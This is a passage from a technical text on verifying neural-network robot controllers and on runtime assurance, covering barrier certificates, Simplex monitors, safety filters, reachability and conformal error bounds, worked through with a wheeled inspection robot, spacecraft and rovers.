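The calculated range of distances grows by about 40% per step, because a wider range gives looser bounds on the speed, which widen the next range. After 0.6 s the range includes positions beyond the halting point, so the verifier cannot rule out an overshoot, even though none occurs.

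Even exact bounds on the network would not remove the problem. When d is between 0.1 and 0.2, the speed is 2d, which lies between 0.2 and 0.4. A verifier that stores only these two ranges has to allow for combinations that cannot occur, such as the largest distance with the lowest speed, and calculates a next range of 0.06 to 0.18. The true range is 0.08 to 0.16, because the robot moves faster when it is further away. To avoid this overestimate, the verifier has to record how the command depends on the state.

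*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) notes that exact verification of the whole loop is possible in principle, but that it takes so much computation that engineers often use sound but incomplete approximations instead. These never prove a false property but may fail to prove a true one, as in the table.

### Certificates that a solver can check

A certificate can cover an unlimited number of steps by means of a single-step proof. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. The solver has to show that if B is at most zero now, it will still be at most zero after the next step. The robot can then never reach an unsafe state, however long it runs. (Engineers also use barrier functions to change commands during operation.)

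For the small network, B = −d is enough to prove that the robot never passes its halting point, a result that six steps of interval reachability could not establish. If d is at least 0.2, the next distance is d − 0.04, which is positive. If d is between 0 and 0.2, the next distance is 0.8d, which is never negative.

Finding such a function is much harder for a robot with many state variables, so developers often train a second neural network to act as the certificate. Training does not guarantee that the certificate is valid, but a verifier can check it. A learned Lyapunov function works the same way, except that the verifier has to show its value falls at every step.

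The 2026 competition included 12 problems about learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each certificate's conditions had to hold throughout a bounded state space. Three tools solved all 12, proving six certificates valid and finding violations in the other six, so a learned certificate counts as evidence only after it has been checked.

### A docking spacecraft

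Spacecraft docking suits these methods because the state has few variables and the equations of motion are well known. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a proof about a network that docks one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. The proof shows that the network always docks eventually from anywhere in a bounded region around the target (liveness) and never makes contact above a safe speed (safety). This is a stronger result than a bound on each thrust command. Such proofs are limited to small sets of observations and actions and fairly simple dynamics, according to the programme's own account.

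Newer studies use larger networks. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a docking problem with four, for position and velocity in two directions. The docking controller has two hidden layers of 256 units and updates its thrust once a second for 40 steps. That is a demanding number of steps for a verifier, but it covers only 40 seconds of flight. The half-hour approach used earlier as an example would take 1,800 steps, so it would need either a much longer calculation or a certificate.

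Another option is to limit the network's role in control. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), a conventional linear controller steers a 12 kg spacecraft, and a neural network adds a correction to the thrust. The analysis aims to bound how strongly thrust disturbances can affect the spacecraft's relative motion. Such a bound helps developers compare controllers, but they must convert it into a distance or contact speed before it can support a safety property.

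### Where these proofs stop

Like the proofs for hand-written behaviours, these proofs hold only for the modelled robot. If speed commands take 0.3 s to reach the wheels, for instance, the inspection robot overshoots its halting point by about 4 cm despite the proof. A 12 kg spacecraft that has used 1 kg of propellant accelerates 9% more for the same thrust. The developer can include ranges for delay and mass in the model, but this loosens the bounds. In the competition's drone problem, the motion model is a small neural network trained to approximate a quadrotor's dynamics, so the stability proofs apply to that approximation.

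Camera inputs cause a more basic difficulty, because nobody can write down the set of pixel values that show a person in the way a developer can write "distance between 0.2 and 0.6 m" as a region. Verifiers therefore check small changes to particular images. The competition's indoor camera problem allows movements of around 0.01 mm, which a camera on the inspection robot would cover in 5 microseconds at top speed. Covering 1 m of movement in one direction would take about 50,000 such regions for a single scene.

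One way round this is to join the controller to a second network that generates camera images from a few numbers. Ladner and colleagues include an aircraft taxiing controller of this kind. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The region is then easy to specify, and several tools solved all 60 cases. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to glare on a wet runway if the generator never produces it.

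Size is also a barrier to verifying the newest policies, some of which have billions of parameters. The competition's vision transformers had at most 76,000, and their designers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow. Even so, the winner proved only 123 of 200 cases in which each pixel value could change by 1/255. A policy with 3 billion parameters would be about 40,000 times larger. For now, a developer using such a policy has to rely on other evidence, such as sampled tests, and on a separate safety function.

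### When a proof fails

A verifier reports that the property holds, that it is violated, or that the answer is unknown. If training had left the small network's second weight at 1.5 instead of 2, the verifier would report a violation with an input and output such as d = 0.6, u = 0.6. The interval bounds of −0.4 to 1.2 for the original network would give "unknown", because they neither prove the property nor identify an input that breaks it. For a behaviour tree, BehaVerify can draw its counterexample as one picture of the tree for each tick.

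The engineer should first run a reported counterexample through the software installed on the robot, since small rounding differences can change the result near a limit. The competition's organisers similarly run each counterexample in a fixed version of a reference program.

If the violation is real, the engineer next checks whether the robot could ever receive that input. A counterexample for a laser-based policy might have neighbouring beams that alternate between 0.3 m and 10 m. A row of thin table legs could produce a similar scan, so excluding such scans from the region is justified only if the operating envelope rules them out or the robot can detect them and stop. The property itself may also be wrong, as it was for the 35 ACAS Xu networks.

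If the network is at fault, the engineer can add similar cases to the training data and retrain the network. Retraining can change every weight, so the engineer then has to repeat all the earlier proofs. Some training methods make networks easier to verify, but training for robustness can reduce performance. In the competition, an image classifier trained to tolerate pixel changes of 2/255 was 84% accurate, while one of the same design trained for 8/255 was 57% accurate.

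If a verifier returns "unknown", more computing time, smaller input regions or a smaller network may be enough to resolve it. If the result is still "unknown", the developer cannot treat the absence of a counterexample as proof, and has to design the rest of the robot as though the policy could give the dangerous command.

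## Bounding a controller at run time

When a verifier cannot rule out a dangerous command, the developer can still keep that command from reaching the motors. Runtime assurance checks an unproven controller's commands while the robot operates, and replaces or changes the unsafe ones. Engineers then need a proof for the checking mechanism instead of the controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes.

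The method already works on fighter aircraft, where the pilot takes the place of the unproven controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

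### The Simplex architecture

Engineers devised the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: an unproven controller for normal operation, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two drives the motors. In every cycle, the unproven controller outputs a command. The monitor predicts the state the robot would be in after executing it for one cycle, and checks whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe starting from that state. If it could, the command goes to the motors; otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

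The fallback can always take over in time because the previous check already covered the robot's present state. A robot that starts in a state the fallback can handle therefore stays within the set of such states, which engineers call the recoverable region. This region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but cannot avoid it.

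### The check on the inspection robot

The inspection robot's fallback is the safety brake. Suppose the robot is 1.40 m from a wall, moving towards it at 1.5 m/s, and the policy requests an acceleration of 1 m/s² in two successive cycles. Drive commands act immediately, but the brake acts after a 0.3 s delay, during which the drive holds the speed constant. As before, the distance needed is the stopping distance plus the 0.1 m sensing error.

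| | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 1.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| Present distance | 1.40 m | 1.245 m |
| Speed after the command | 1.6 m/s | 1.7 m/s |
| Distance remaining after the command | 1.245 m | 1.08 m |
| Distance then needed | 1.22 m | 1.33 m |
| Monitor's decision | Pass | Reject and brake |

After the rejection, the robot covers 0.48 m before the brake acts and 0.64 m while braking. It stops with a measured 12.5 cm to spare, but up to 10 cm of that may be sensing error.

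A monitor that checked only the present state would fail here. At the start of the second cycle, the robot has 1.245 m left and needs 1.22 m to stop, so the monitor would allow the request. One cycle later, the robot would be travelling at 1.7 m/s with 1.08 m left, and even if it braked immediately, it would hit the wall at about 0.8 m/s.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to look one step ahead. The monitor can simulate the command, as in the table. It can calculate a reachable set, which allows for uncertainty in the robot's response. Or it can ignore the command and use a region shrunk by the most that any command could change the state in one cycle. The choice affects the verdict. If the drive's actual acceleration may differ from the request by 0.5 m/s², the first request would fail too, because the robot could reach 1.65 m/s after the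 first cycle, with 1.24 m remaining and 1.28 m needed.

### Changing the command instead

A safety filter changes a dangerous command to a nearby safe one. In the second cycle, the filter replaces the requested +1 m/s² with about −1.2 m/s², the closest acceleration that still lets the robot stop before the wall. The robot is then 1.09 m from the wall, moving at 1.48 m/s, and needs all of that distance to stop. Even if the policy keeps requesting acceleration, the safety brake never has to act, because the filter commands about −1.4 m/s² in the next cycle and then brakes more and more gently as the robot slows.

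The smoother stop relies on the drive. If the drive ignored the −1.2 m/s² command and held 1.6 m/s for one cycle, the safety brake would act too late and the robot would hit the wall at about 0.4 m/s. The developer must either include the drive in the safety function or keep one more cycle's travel in reserve, which is 0.16 m at this speed.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a standard way to build such a filter. The engineer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. (This is the opposite sign from the barrier certificate B described earlier.) For the inspection robot, h can be the distance left over after a safety stop:

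h = d − 0.3v − v²/4 − 0.1,

where d is the measured distance and v the speed. The filter permits only commands for which dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive constant. The spare distance may shrink, but its rate of shrinking has to fall to zero as h does, so h never becomes negative.

Since d falls at the rate v and the command u is the acceleration, dh/dt = −v − (0.3 + v/2)u. The condition becomes

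u ≤ (γh − v)/(0.3 + v/2).

With γ = 10 per second, the limit in the first cycle is +1.3 m/s², so the filter allows the request for +1 m/s². In the second cycle, the limit is −1.23 m/s², close to the one-step answer. With γ = 2 per second, the filter already intervenes in the first cycle and commands −0.9 m/s².

Most robots have several motors and more than one constraint. If the equations of motion have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter solves

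minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h) ≥ 0,

where u_des is the requested command and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as γh. Each further hazard adds a constraint of the same kind. The constraints are linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

Proving that a permitted command always exists is the hard part. When the inspection robot is on the edge of the safe region at 2 m/s, its drive must slow it at 1.54 m/s². If the drive could manage only 1 m/s², the filter would have no permitted command on that edge at any speed above 0.6 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases, and here the safety brake would fill that role. The function must also contain the right variables. The simpler choice h = d does not work, because its rate of change is −v, which the acceleration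 command does not affect immediately. Higher-order barrier functions were developed for this situation.

The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outside users upload code for its swarm of small robots, uses barrier functions to adjust the robots' commands and prevent collisions, because checking every program in advance would take far too long. The laboratory plans the robots' movements with a model that assumes each robot reaches its commanded velocity instantly, which makes the safe region easy to find.

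### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

For a wheeled robot facing a wall, an engineer can write down the safe region by hand. For more complicated robots, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can calculate it. The method treats safety as a game between the robot and its disturbances, such as wind or a person's movements. It starts with a margin l(x), which is negative in a collision. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from state x if it always chooses the best command and the disturbances are always the worst possible. In discrete time,

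V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) },

where w is the disturbance. The computer divides the states into a grid, sets V equal to l everywhere and applies this rule repeatedly until the values stop changing. In continuous time, the rule becomes a partial differential equation that gives the method its name.

The states where V is at least zero form the largest region in which the robot can remain safe. The calculation also supplies a fallback command for each state, the one that achieves the maximum. The 3.8 m separation distance comes from a very small game of this kind, in which the robot brakes and the person keeps walking towards it. The full method would also consider steering away or reversing.

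The table of values for V grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, two variables need 10,000 entries and four need 100 million. Six need a trillion, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and the 12 variables of a quadrotor would need 10²⁴. Engineers can sometimes split a problem into smaller ones or train a neural network to approximate V, but then they have to prove that the split or the approximation is safe.

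### Shields for discrete choices

For controllers that choose from a short list of actions, a shield removes any action that would leave the robot unable to avoid violating a safety property. An engineer writes the property in temporal logic and builds a finite model of the robot's movements, and software uses both to calculate the permitted actions in each state.

Suppose a robot moves along an aisle at 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per step and can change its speed by at most one at each step. After a step at speed 1, 2 or 3, it needs 0, 1 or 3 further squares, respectively, to stop. If it is moving at speed 2 with five free squares ahead, choosing speed 3 would leave two free squares when it needs three, so the shield removes that choice. Staying at speed 2 would leave three free squares when it needs only one, so the shield allows it.

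Shields suit the sequencer or a behaviour tree better than the policy that steers the robot. Phan and colleagues note that shielding needs finite states and actions, so a robot with continuous speeds first needs a simplified finite model. The developer must then show that the real robot never does anything the model excludes.

### What each variant requires to be proved

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stays in control until a person re-enables the main controller. This is simple to analyse but often ends the mission. Neural Simplex, a variant by Phan and colleagues, returns control automatically. It can do so when simulating the policy for a number of steps predicts no new rejection, or when the robot is well inside the recoverable region. Safety does not depend on the return rule being correct, because the monitor still checks every later command.

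Neural Simplex also retrains the policy while the fallback is in control, penalising the commands that the monitor rejected. In experiments on a simulated inverted pendulum, policies trained with this penalty produced no unrecoverable commands. When the training system instead replaced each bad command with the fallback's command and trained only on the replacement, the finished policies produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. A policy trained behind a filter may therefore come to depend on it, so a developer should also test the policy without the filter.

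Proving a fallback safe can be difficult when the fallback must do more than stop. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design for cyber-physical systems (CPS) that does not need this proof. In each cycle, an unproven fallback proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the policy's command. A decision module simulates the sequence, or calculates its reachable sets if there are disturbances. It accepts the sequence only if the robot would stay safe throughout it and for as long as the robot then repeated the last command. Otherwise, the robot carries out the next command of the last accepted sequence.

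On the inspection robot, the first cycle's sequence would be "accelerate, then brake until stationary", which the module accepts and stores. In the second cycle the module rejects the same proposal, so the robot carries out the stored braking commands. It also does this if the calculation takes too long or the fallback crashes. The robot stays safe by induction, because the stored sequence is safe at the start and only another safe sequence can replace it.

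This proof would also hold for a module that rejected every command. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the policy keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the other two parts are optimal. Real fallbacks are not optimal, so the theorem cannot be used to predict how often a particular robot will stop needlessly. In a simulation with 15 aircraft, neural networks used alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart. A later version, described by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, blends the two controllers' commands to reduce the loss of performance when the system intervenes.

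Barrier-based Simplex keeps the original design's switch but defines the recoverable region by a function h, as a safety filter does. The developer proves that h stays non-negative whenever the fallback is in control, and the monitor switches to the fallback before a command would make h negative. This check is very fast, but a function chosen to make the proof easy may cover only a small part of the true recoverable region.

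| Method | What the developer proves beforehand | What the robot calculates in each cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex | The fallback is safe from every state in the recoverable region | The state after one command |
| Neural Simplex | The same | The same, plus the return rule and any retraining |
| Black-Box Simplex | The decision module accepts only safe sequences, and the first stored sequence is safe | The outcome of a whole sequence |
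| Barrier-based Simplex | h stays non-negative under the fallback | h after one command |
| Barrier-function filter | A permitted command exists everywhere in the safe region | A small optimisation |
| Hamilton-Jacobi monitor | The grid calculation is accurate enough | A table lookup |
| Shield | The finite model covers everything the robot can do | The list of permitted actions |

None of these methods removes the need for an accurate model of the robot and for sensor errors within the assumed limits.

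### Two rovers

Phan and colleagues tested Neural Simplex on a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and a control cycle of 0.1 s. The rover needs 0.2 m to brake from top speed. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 m and 0.01 m for obstacles between the sensors' lines of sight gives a threshold of 0.41 m. At top speed, the fallback controller takes over if the next command would leave the rover less than that distance from an obstacle. Control returns to the policy at 0.81 m. The fallback brakes to a halt, turns to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives away, so a blocked rover can continue its mission.

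The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, for an average of about 16 s in each. When the original policy ran alone from 1,000 starting points, it reached the target in 865 runs and gave an unrecoverable command in 100. After retraining with about 71,000 updates, it reached the target in 970 runs and gave an unrecoverable command in 8. Eight is still far too many for a robot without a monitor. The improvement is also less impressive because the obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing.

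Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, used physical machines. Their rover drives along a corridor using a policy with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained in simulation. The policy and the safety software run on one chip, in two compartments separated by a hypervisor, a small control program. Only the safety compartment can command the motors. It divides the space around the rover into three zones: one limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, one limits it to 1 m/s, and one triggers a stop that an operator must acknowledge. Three of the study's authors have a financial interest in the company that makes the hypervisor.

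The team drove the rover towards a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s, and the zones stopped it in time. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, it began to stop within the 0.1 s laser cycle. In a simulated cyber-attack that doubled the policy's speed commands to 2 m/s, the zones slowed the rover in the bends and it completed the 20 m course. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works on real hardware, but they were too few to estimate a failure rate.

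In the same study, the team balanced a pendulum with a control cycle of 4 ms. The monitor used the region xᵀPx < 1, where x is the state and P is a matrix chosen so that the fallback can recover from anywhere inside. The team left out the one-step-ahead check because computing time was short and the region was a cautious estimate. This caused no failures, but they acknowledged that a design should include the check. In 10,000 measurements, the longest delay in getting a command from the policy was 3.976 ms, just 0.024 ms under the cycle time. A late command would not have been dangerous, because the monitor also switches to the fallback when no new command arrives.

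### When stopping is not safe

Every fallback must bring the robot to a state, or a repeating pattern of states, in which it can remain safely. Wheeled robots can halt and fixed-wing aircraft can circle, but a walking robot that freezes mid-stride falls over. In a simple model of walking, a robot moving at speed v with its centre of mass at height z comes to rest only if it places a foot v√(z/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, this distance is 0.30 m. The fallback therefore has to make the robot take another step, and the monitor has to check that the floor is clear where the foot will land.

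A spacecraft near another has a similar problem, because bringing its relative speed to zero keeps it in place only if it is directly ahead of or behind the other craft on the same orbit. At 100 m above or below, with an orbit of about 102 minutes, it would drift some 60 m in the next ten minutes. Hobbs and colleagues' fallback is an ellipse around the target, twice as long as it is wide, which a spacecraft at the right velocity follows without using its thrusters. In their simulation, a 50 kg craft with 0.5 N thrusters has to stay at least 0.5 km from the target. An ellipse with a half-width of 0.5 km involves speeds of 0.5 to 1.0 m/s, and these thrusters take 100 s to change the craft's velocity by 1 m/s, so the monitor has to predict minutes ahead. A craft about to grip its target is already inside any ellipse that clears the target. It has to fall back by retreating under thrust, which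 requires working thrusters and enough propellant.

The fallback should usually be simple, even where a better manoeuvre exists. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has only one manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already understood. Some designs have several manoeuvres and start the last usable one just before it becomes too late. Two monitors can conflict by requiring different manoeuvres. One experimental aircraft system deals with the most urgent danger first, so it may leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground. A factory robot that did the same might reverse towards a person to avoid a falling load.

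### Rapid switching

If the monitor returns control to the policy as soon as the robot is safe again, the policy may immediately repeat its bad command. The robot then alternates between the two controllers, which wears out its brakes and motors and can make the robot unstable. A gap between the threshold for switching to the fallback and the threshold for switching back prevents this. The simulated rover's gap is 0.4 m, the distance it travels in five cycles at top speed. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum switches to the fallback at an index of 1 and switches back only below 0.1.

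A latched stop prevents rapid switching because it lasts until a separate condition is met. The corridor rover's operator can walk over and restart it. A rover on another planet might wait hours for permission to restart, so its designers have more reason to let control return automatically.

### Faults in common

The fallback is of little use if the same fault affects both the policy and the monitor. In the corridor rover, the safety compartment reduces each laser scan to three distances, which go to both the monitor and the policy. If this step lost an obstacle, neither would respond to it. The hypervisor keeps a software fault or an attack in one compartment from spreading, but both compartments depend on the same chip. The inspection robot's safety brake has its own scanner to avoid this kind of shared failure.

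The safety argument for the corridor rover's side zones depends partly on the policy, which the design treats as untrustworthy. The corridor was only about 2 m wide, and cautious side zones would have caused many false stops, so the team made them smaller. They justified this partly by the policy's output limit of 1 m/s, but the simulated attack doubled that limit. Although the rover avoided the walls in that run, the argument for the side zones no longer applied.

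If the model is wrong, the policy's monitor and its fallback can both fail. If the floor is wet and the inspection robot brakes at only 1 m/s², the rejection in the second cycle comes too late, and the robot hits the wall at about 1 m/s. Black-Box Simplex would fail in the same way, since its simulation would use the same wrong braking figure.

### Limits that stop the work

A cautious monitor can make a robot useless. In the barrier-function filter, a small γ makes the robot slow down long before it has to. The inspection robot needs 1.7 m to stop from 2 m/s. When it drives towards a wall at that speed, the filter starts to slow it 1.9 m from the wall if γ is 10, 2.7 m away if γ is 2, and 5.7 m away if γ is 0.5. With the last setting, the robot could never hold top speed in an aisle 5 m long.

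The developers of Auto GCAS measured how late an intervention could be. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 s remained to avoid a collision, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. They ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In support of this order, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The developer of a factory robot should therefore record every intervention during trials, along with the time that remained, and treat frequent early ones as a design fault.

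## When the monitor itself is wrong

A proof of the switching rule shows that the monitor decides correctly about the state it receives. That state is an estimate, and if it is wrong, a correct rule can pass a harmful command. The inspection robot's monitor allows for a sensing error of up to 0.1 m. Suppose the error is 0.2 m, and the scanner reads 1.40 m when the robot is 1.20 m from the wall. The robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, and the monitor passes the policy's request to accelerate. The monitor rejects the next request and brakes from 1.6 m/s, but stopping takes 1.12 m and only 1.045 m remains. The robot hits the wall at about 0.5 m/s. If the monitor had braked one cycle earlier, the robot would have stopped 19 cm short of the wall.

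### Repeated proposals

Some controllers propose more than one command. A language model can offer another plan after a rejection, and a planner that samples at random may generate 50 candidates and use the best one the monitor accepts. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this affects a monitor that tests each proposal separately. The September preprint is an early draft (version 0.5) with proofs but no experiments.

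Suppose every proposal is dangerous and the monitor wrongly admits each one with probability α. If the errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one of k proposals is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. The table uses α = 5% and adds the two extreme cases.

| Proposals | All errors coincide | Independent errors | No two errors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

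Which column applies depends on how the monitor works. The inspection robot's monitor checks every command against the same distance reading, so its errors mostly coincide and retrying adds little risk. A monitor that runs a new random simulation for each proposal is closer to the independent case, where ordinary retrying adds more risk even if the policy is not adversarial.

### Certifying the whole set of commands

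Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have the monitor calculate the set of permitted commands before it checks any proposal. The relevant error is then a set that contains at least one unsafe command, meaning one after which the fallback could no longer keep the robot safe. If the chance of that error is 1%, the chance of admitting any unsafe proposal is at most 1%, however many proposals the policy makes.

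The monitor builds the set by considering every state consistent with its sensor data and keeping only the commands that are safe in all of them. If the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and the measured distance is 1.40 m, the true distance could be as short as 1.30 m. The robot could still stop after any acceleration up to about 1.2 m/s², so the set contains every acceleration up to that value. The monitor calculates this limit with fixed arithmetic, so random error can come only from the state estimate.

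For a whole run, Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of violating the safety property is at most

Γ + Σεₜ + η,

where Γ is the chance that the true state ever leaves the estimated range, εₜ is the chance that the monitor miscalculates the set at step t, and η is the chance that the design-time proof, including the proof of the fallback, does not hold. With fixed arithmetic, every εₜ is zero. No term refers to the policy, so the developer could retrain or replace it without changing the bound.

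This would be very useful to a developer who updates a policy every month, but it depends on strong assumptions. The policy must have no other route to the motors. The monitor must not relax its checks based on anything the policy reports, so a rule that skips the check when the policy reports 99% confidence would invalidate the bound. The fallback must also work from every state the monitor lets the robot reach.

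The hardest assumption to justify is that Γ stays the same whichever policy controls the robot. A new policy might take the robot past polished metal cabinets, where the scanner makes larger errors. Those errors would increase Γ even though the monitor itself had not changed.

Developers can also underestimate Γ by combining risks incorrectly. If each of a state's 13 components is within its own range 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all 13 are within range at once only 51% of the time. Risks also accumulate over time. At ten cycles a second, a one-in-a-million chance of a bad estimate in each cycle can add up to a risk of as much as 3.6% an hour, which is 36,000 times the highest rate in PL d.

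### A glass door

Some errors occur because the sensors do not supply the necessary information. Suppose a clean glass door closes off a corridor, and the inspection robot's laser passes through the glass and measures the far wall. The readings are then the same as for an open corridor. Wan and colleagues prove that any monitor in this position must satisfy

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α is the chance that the monitor permits driving when the door is there, and β is the chance that it refuses when the corridor is open. The third term, δ, measures how well the sensor data separate the two situations. It is the largest difference between the probability of any set of readings in one situation and the probability of the same set in the other. It ranges from 0 for identically distributed data to 1 for data that never overlap.

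With the laser alone, δ is 0 because the glass and the open corridor produce identical readings, so the monitor cannot treat them differently. If it lets the robot drive down the open corridor 95% of the time, β is 0.05 and α is at least 0.95, so it also lets the robot drive at the glass at least 95% of the time. Taking more laser readings does not help, and neither does the separate scanner on the safety brake if it is also a laser.

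Sonar can help distinguish the glass door from an open corridor because glass reflects sound. Suppose the sensor detects an echo from the door 90% of the time and reports a false echo in the open corridor 2% of the time. Then δ is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. A monitor that permits driving only when the sonar reports no echo will permit it in the open corridor 98% of the time, so α is at least 1 − 0.02 − 0.88 = 0.10. This monitor achieves that limit because the sonar misses the door 10% of the time.

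If the monitor required three clear sonar readings and their errors were independent, it would miss the door 0.1% of the time, while false echoes would stop the robot in about 6% of open corridors. But the errors may not be independent. If the door stands at an angle that deflects the sound, the sonar could miss it on every reading.

The robot can still use the corridor safely despite this limit. The site's operators could put an opaque strip on the glass at scanner height, which would remove the ambiguity before the robot arrives. Alternatively, the robot could creep forward at a speed where touching the glass would do no harm, which is safe in both situations.

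### What conformal prediction promises

A developer who cannot derive a strict error bound can estimate one from data. Conformal prediction does this for any predictor, including a neural network, without assuming how the errors are distributed. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) applies it to the error in a robot's estimated state over a whole run.

For the inspection robot, the developer could make 99 calibration runs while a camera system measures the robot's true position, and record the largest distance error in each run. If the 95th smallest of these 99 values is 0.12 m, there is at least a 95% probability that the error will stay within 0.12 m throughout the next run. For N calibration runs and a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the value at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, when the errors are sorted from smallest to largest.

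The guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Runs on the same floor with the same policy may meet this condition. A new policy, dirt on the scanner or a rearranged factory can break it. For this reason, Wan and colleagues note that a conformal bound calibrated with one policy does not by itself establish their claim about all policies.

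Even when the condition holds, the 95% is an average, so the errors could all occur in one aisle with reflective shelving, where the bound might fail on every visit. Small miss rates also need a lot of data, because N runs can give a finite bound only for rates of at least 1/(N + 1). A 1% rate needs at least 99 runs, and a rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999.

### Filters that adapt to their errors

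Successive moments within a run are not exchangeable, because each position depends on the last. Adaptive conformal inference deals with this by changing the error margin as errors occur. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this method to adjust a learned reachability filter. A neural network approximates the Hamilton-Jacobi value from camera images. This value is the smallest safety margin the robot will have if it acts as safely as possible. The filter switches to a learned safe policy when the predicted value of the next command, minus a correction for past errors, is too low.

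After each step, the filter compares its prediction with an updated value based on the new image. It counts an error if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the correction. The filter then updates its working miss rate using αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ), where errₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A lower rate means a larger correction. In one experiment, the team set α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so an error lowers the working rate by 0.04 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.01. Five errors in a row reduce the rate from 0.2 to zero, and the safe policy then takes over regardless of the prediction. At top speed, the inspection robot travels 1 m in five cycles.

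The guarantee applies to the long-run average error rate. If the working rate starts at 0.2, the share of errors over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T. This bound is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 points after 100, so up to 37% of the first 100 predictions could be wrong. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, and they do not claim that the learned safe policy is itself safe.

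The filter was tested only in simulation. In one task, a car drove towards goals among obstacles for 1,000 steps per run. The unfiltered policy averaged 287 unsafe steps, a filter with a fixed threshold 140, and the adaptive filter between 20 and 54, depending on the target miss rate. With either filter, the car reached about one goal per run instead of six. The improvement over the fixed threshold is large, but the learned network also determined which steps counted as unsafe, so these are not counts of collisions. The error signal depends on the same network. If the network misjudges a glass door in the same way at every step, successive values agree and the filter does not become more cautious.

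Other designs address gaps in this method. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) makes the correction larger for more severe violations, whereas the standard rule does not account for severity. *When World Models Lie* (2026) keeps the filter at its most cautious setting at the start of a run, when there are few errors to learn from.

### Deadlines for controllers that recover

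A monitor can also wrongly stop a controller that was about to recover. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes a spacecraft controller that infers faults in its actuators and adapts to them. In simulation, it recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's direction. Just after such a fault, the actuator pushes the wrong way, and a monitor that immediately latches the spacecraft into a safe mode gives the controller no time to adapt.

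Shojaei's remedy is a recovery deadline based on conformal prediction. For example, suppose a developer records the recovery times in 99 successful simulations and the 95th shortest is 12 s. When the controller recovers from a similar fault, it will do so within 12 s at least 95% of the time, so the monitor waits that long before intervening. Shojaei reports that the deadline kept the controller 94.5% autonomous while catching cases where it did not recover.

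Waiting is acceptable only if the spacecraft is far enough from its target, because at an approach speed of 5 cm/s it moves 60 cm closer in 12 s. The calibration also has to match the fault. A retrained version of Shojaei's controller scored only 57% to 67% on faults outside the original training range.

### Detecting unfamiliar input and coming failures

A novelty detector warns when a robot's sensor data differ from the data the detector learned as normal. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) trained one on simulated movements of the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The detector compares each joint and motion signal with its expected range fifty times a second and raises an alarm when a signal deviates clearly more than anything in the calibration data. The team set the thresholds for the real robot from three one-minute runs.

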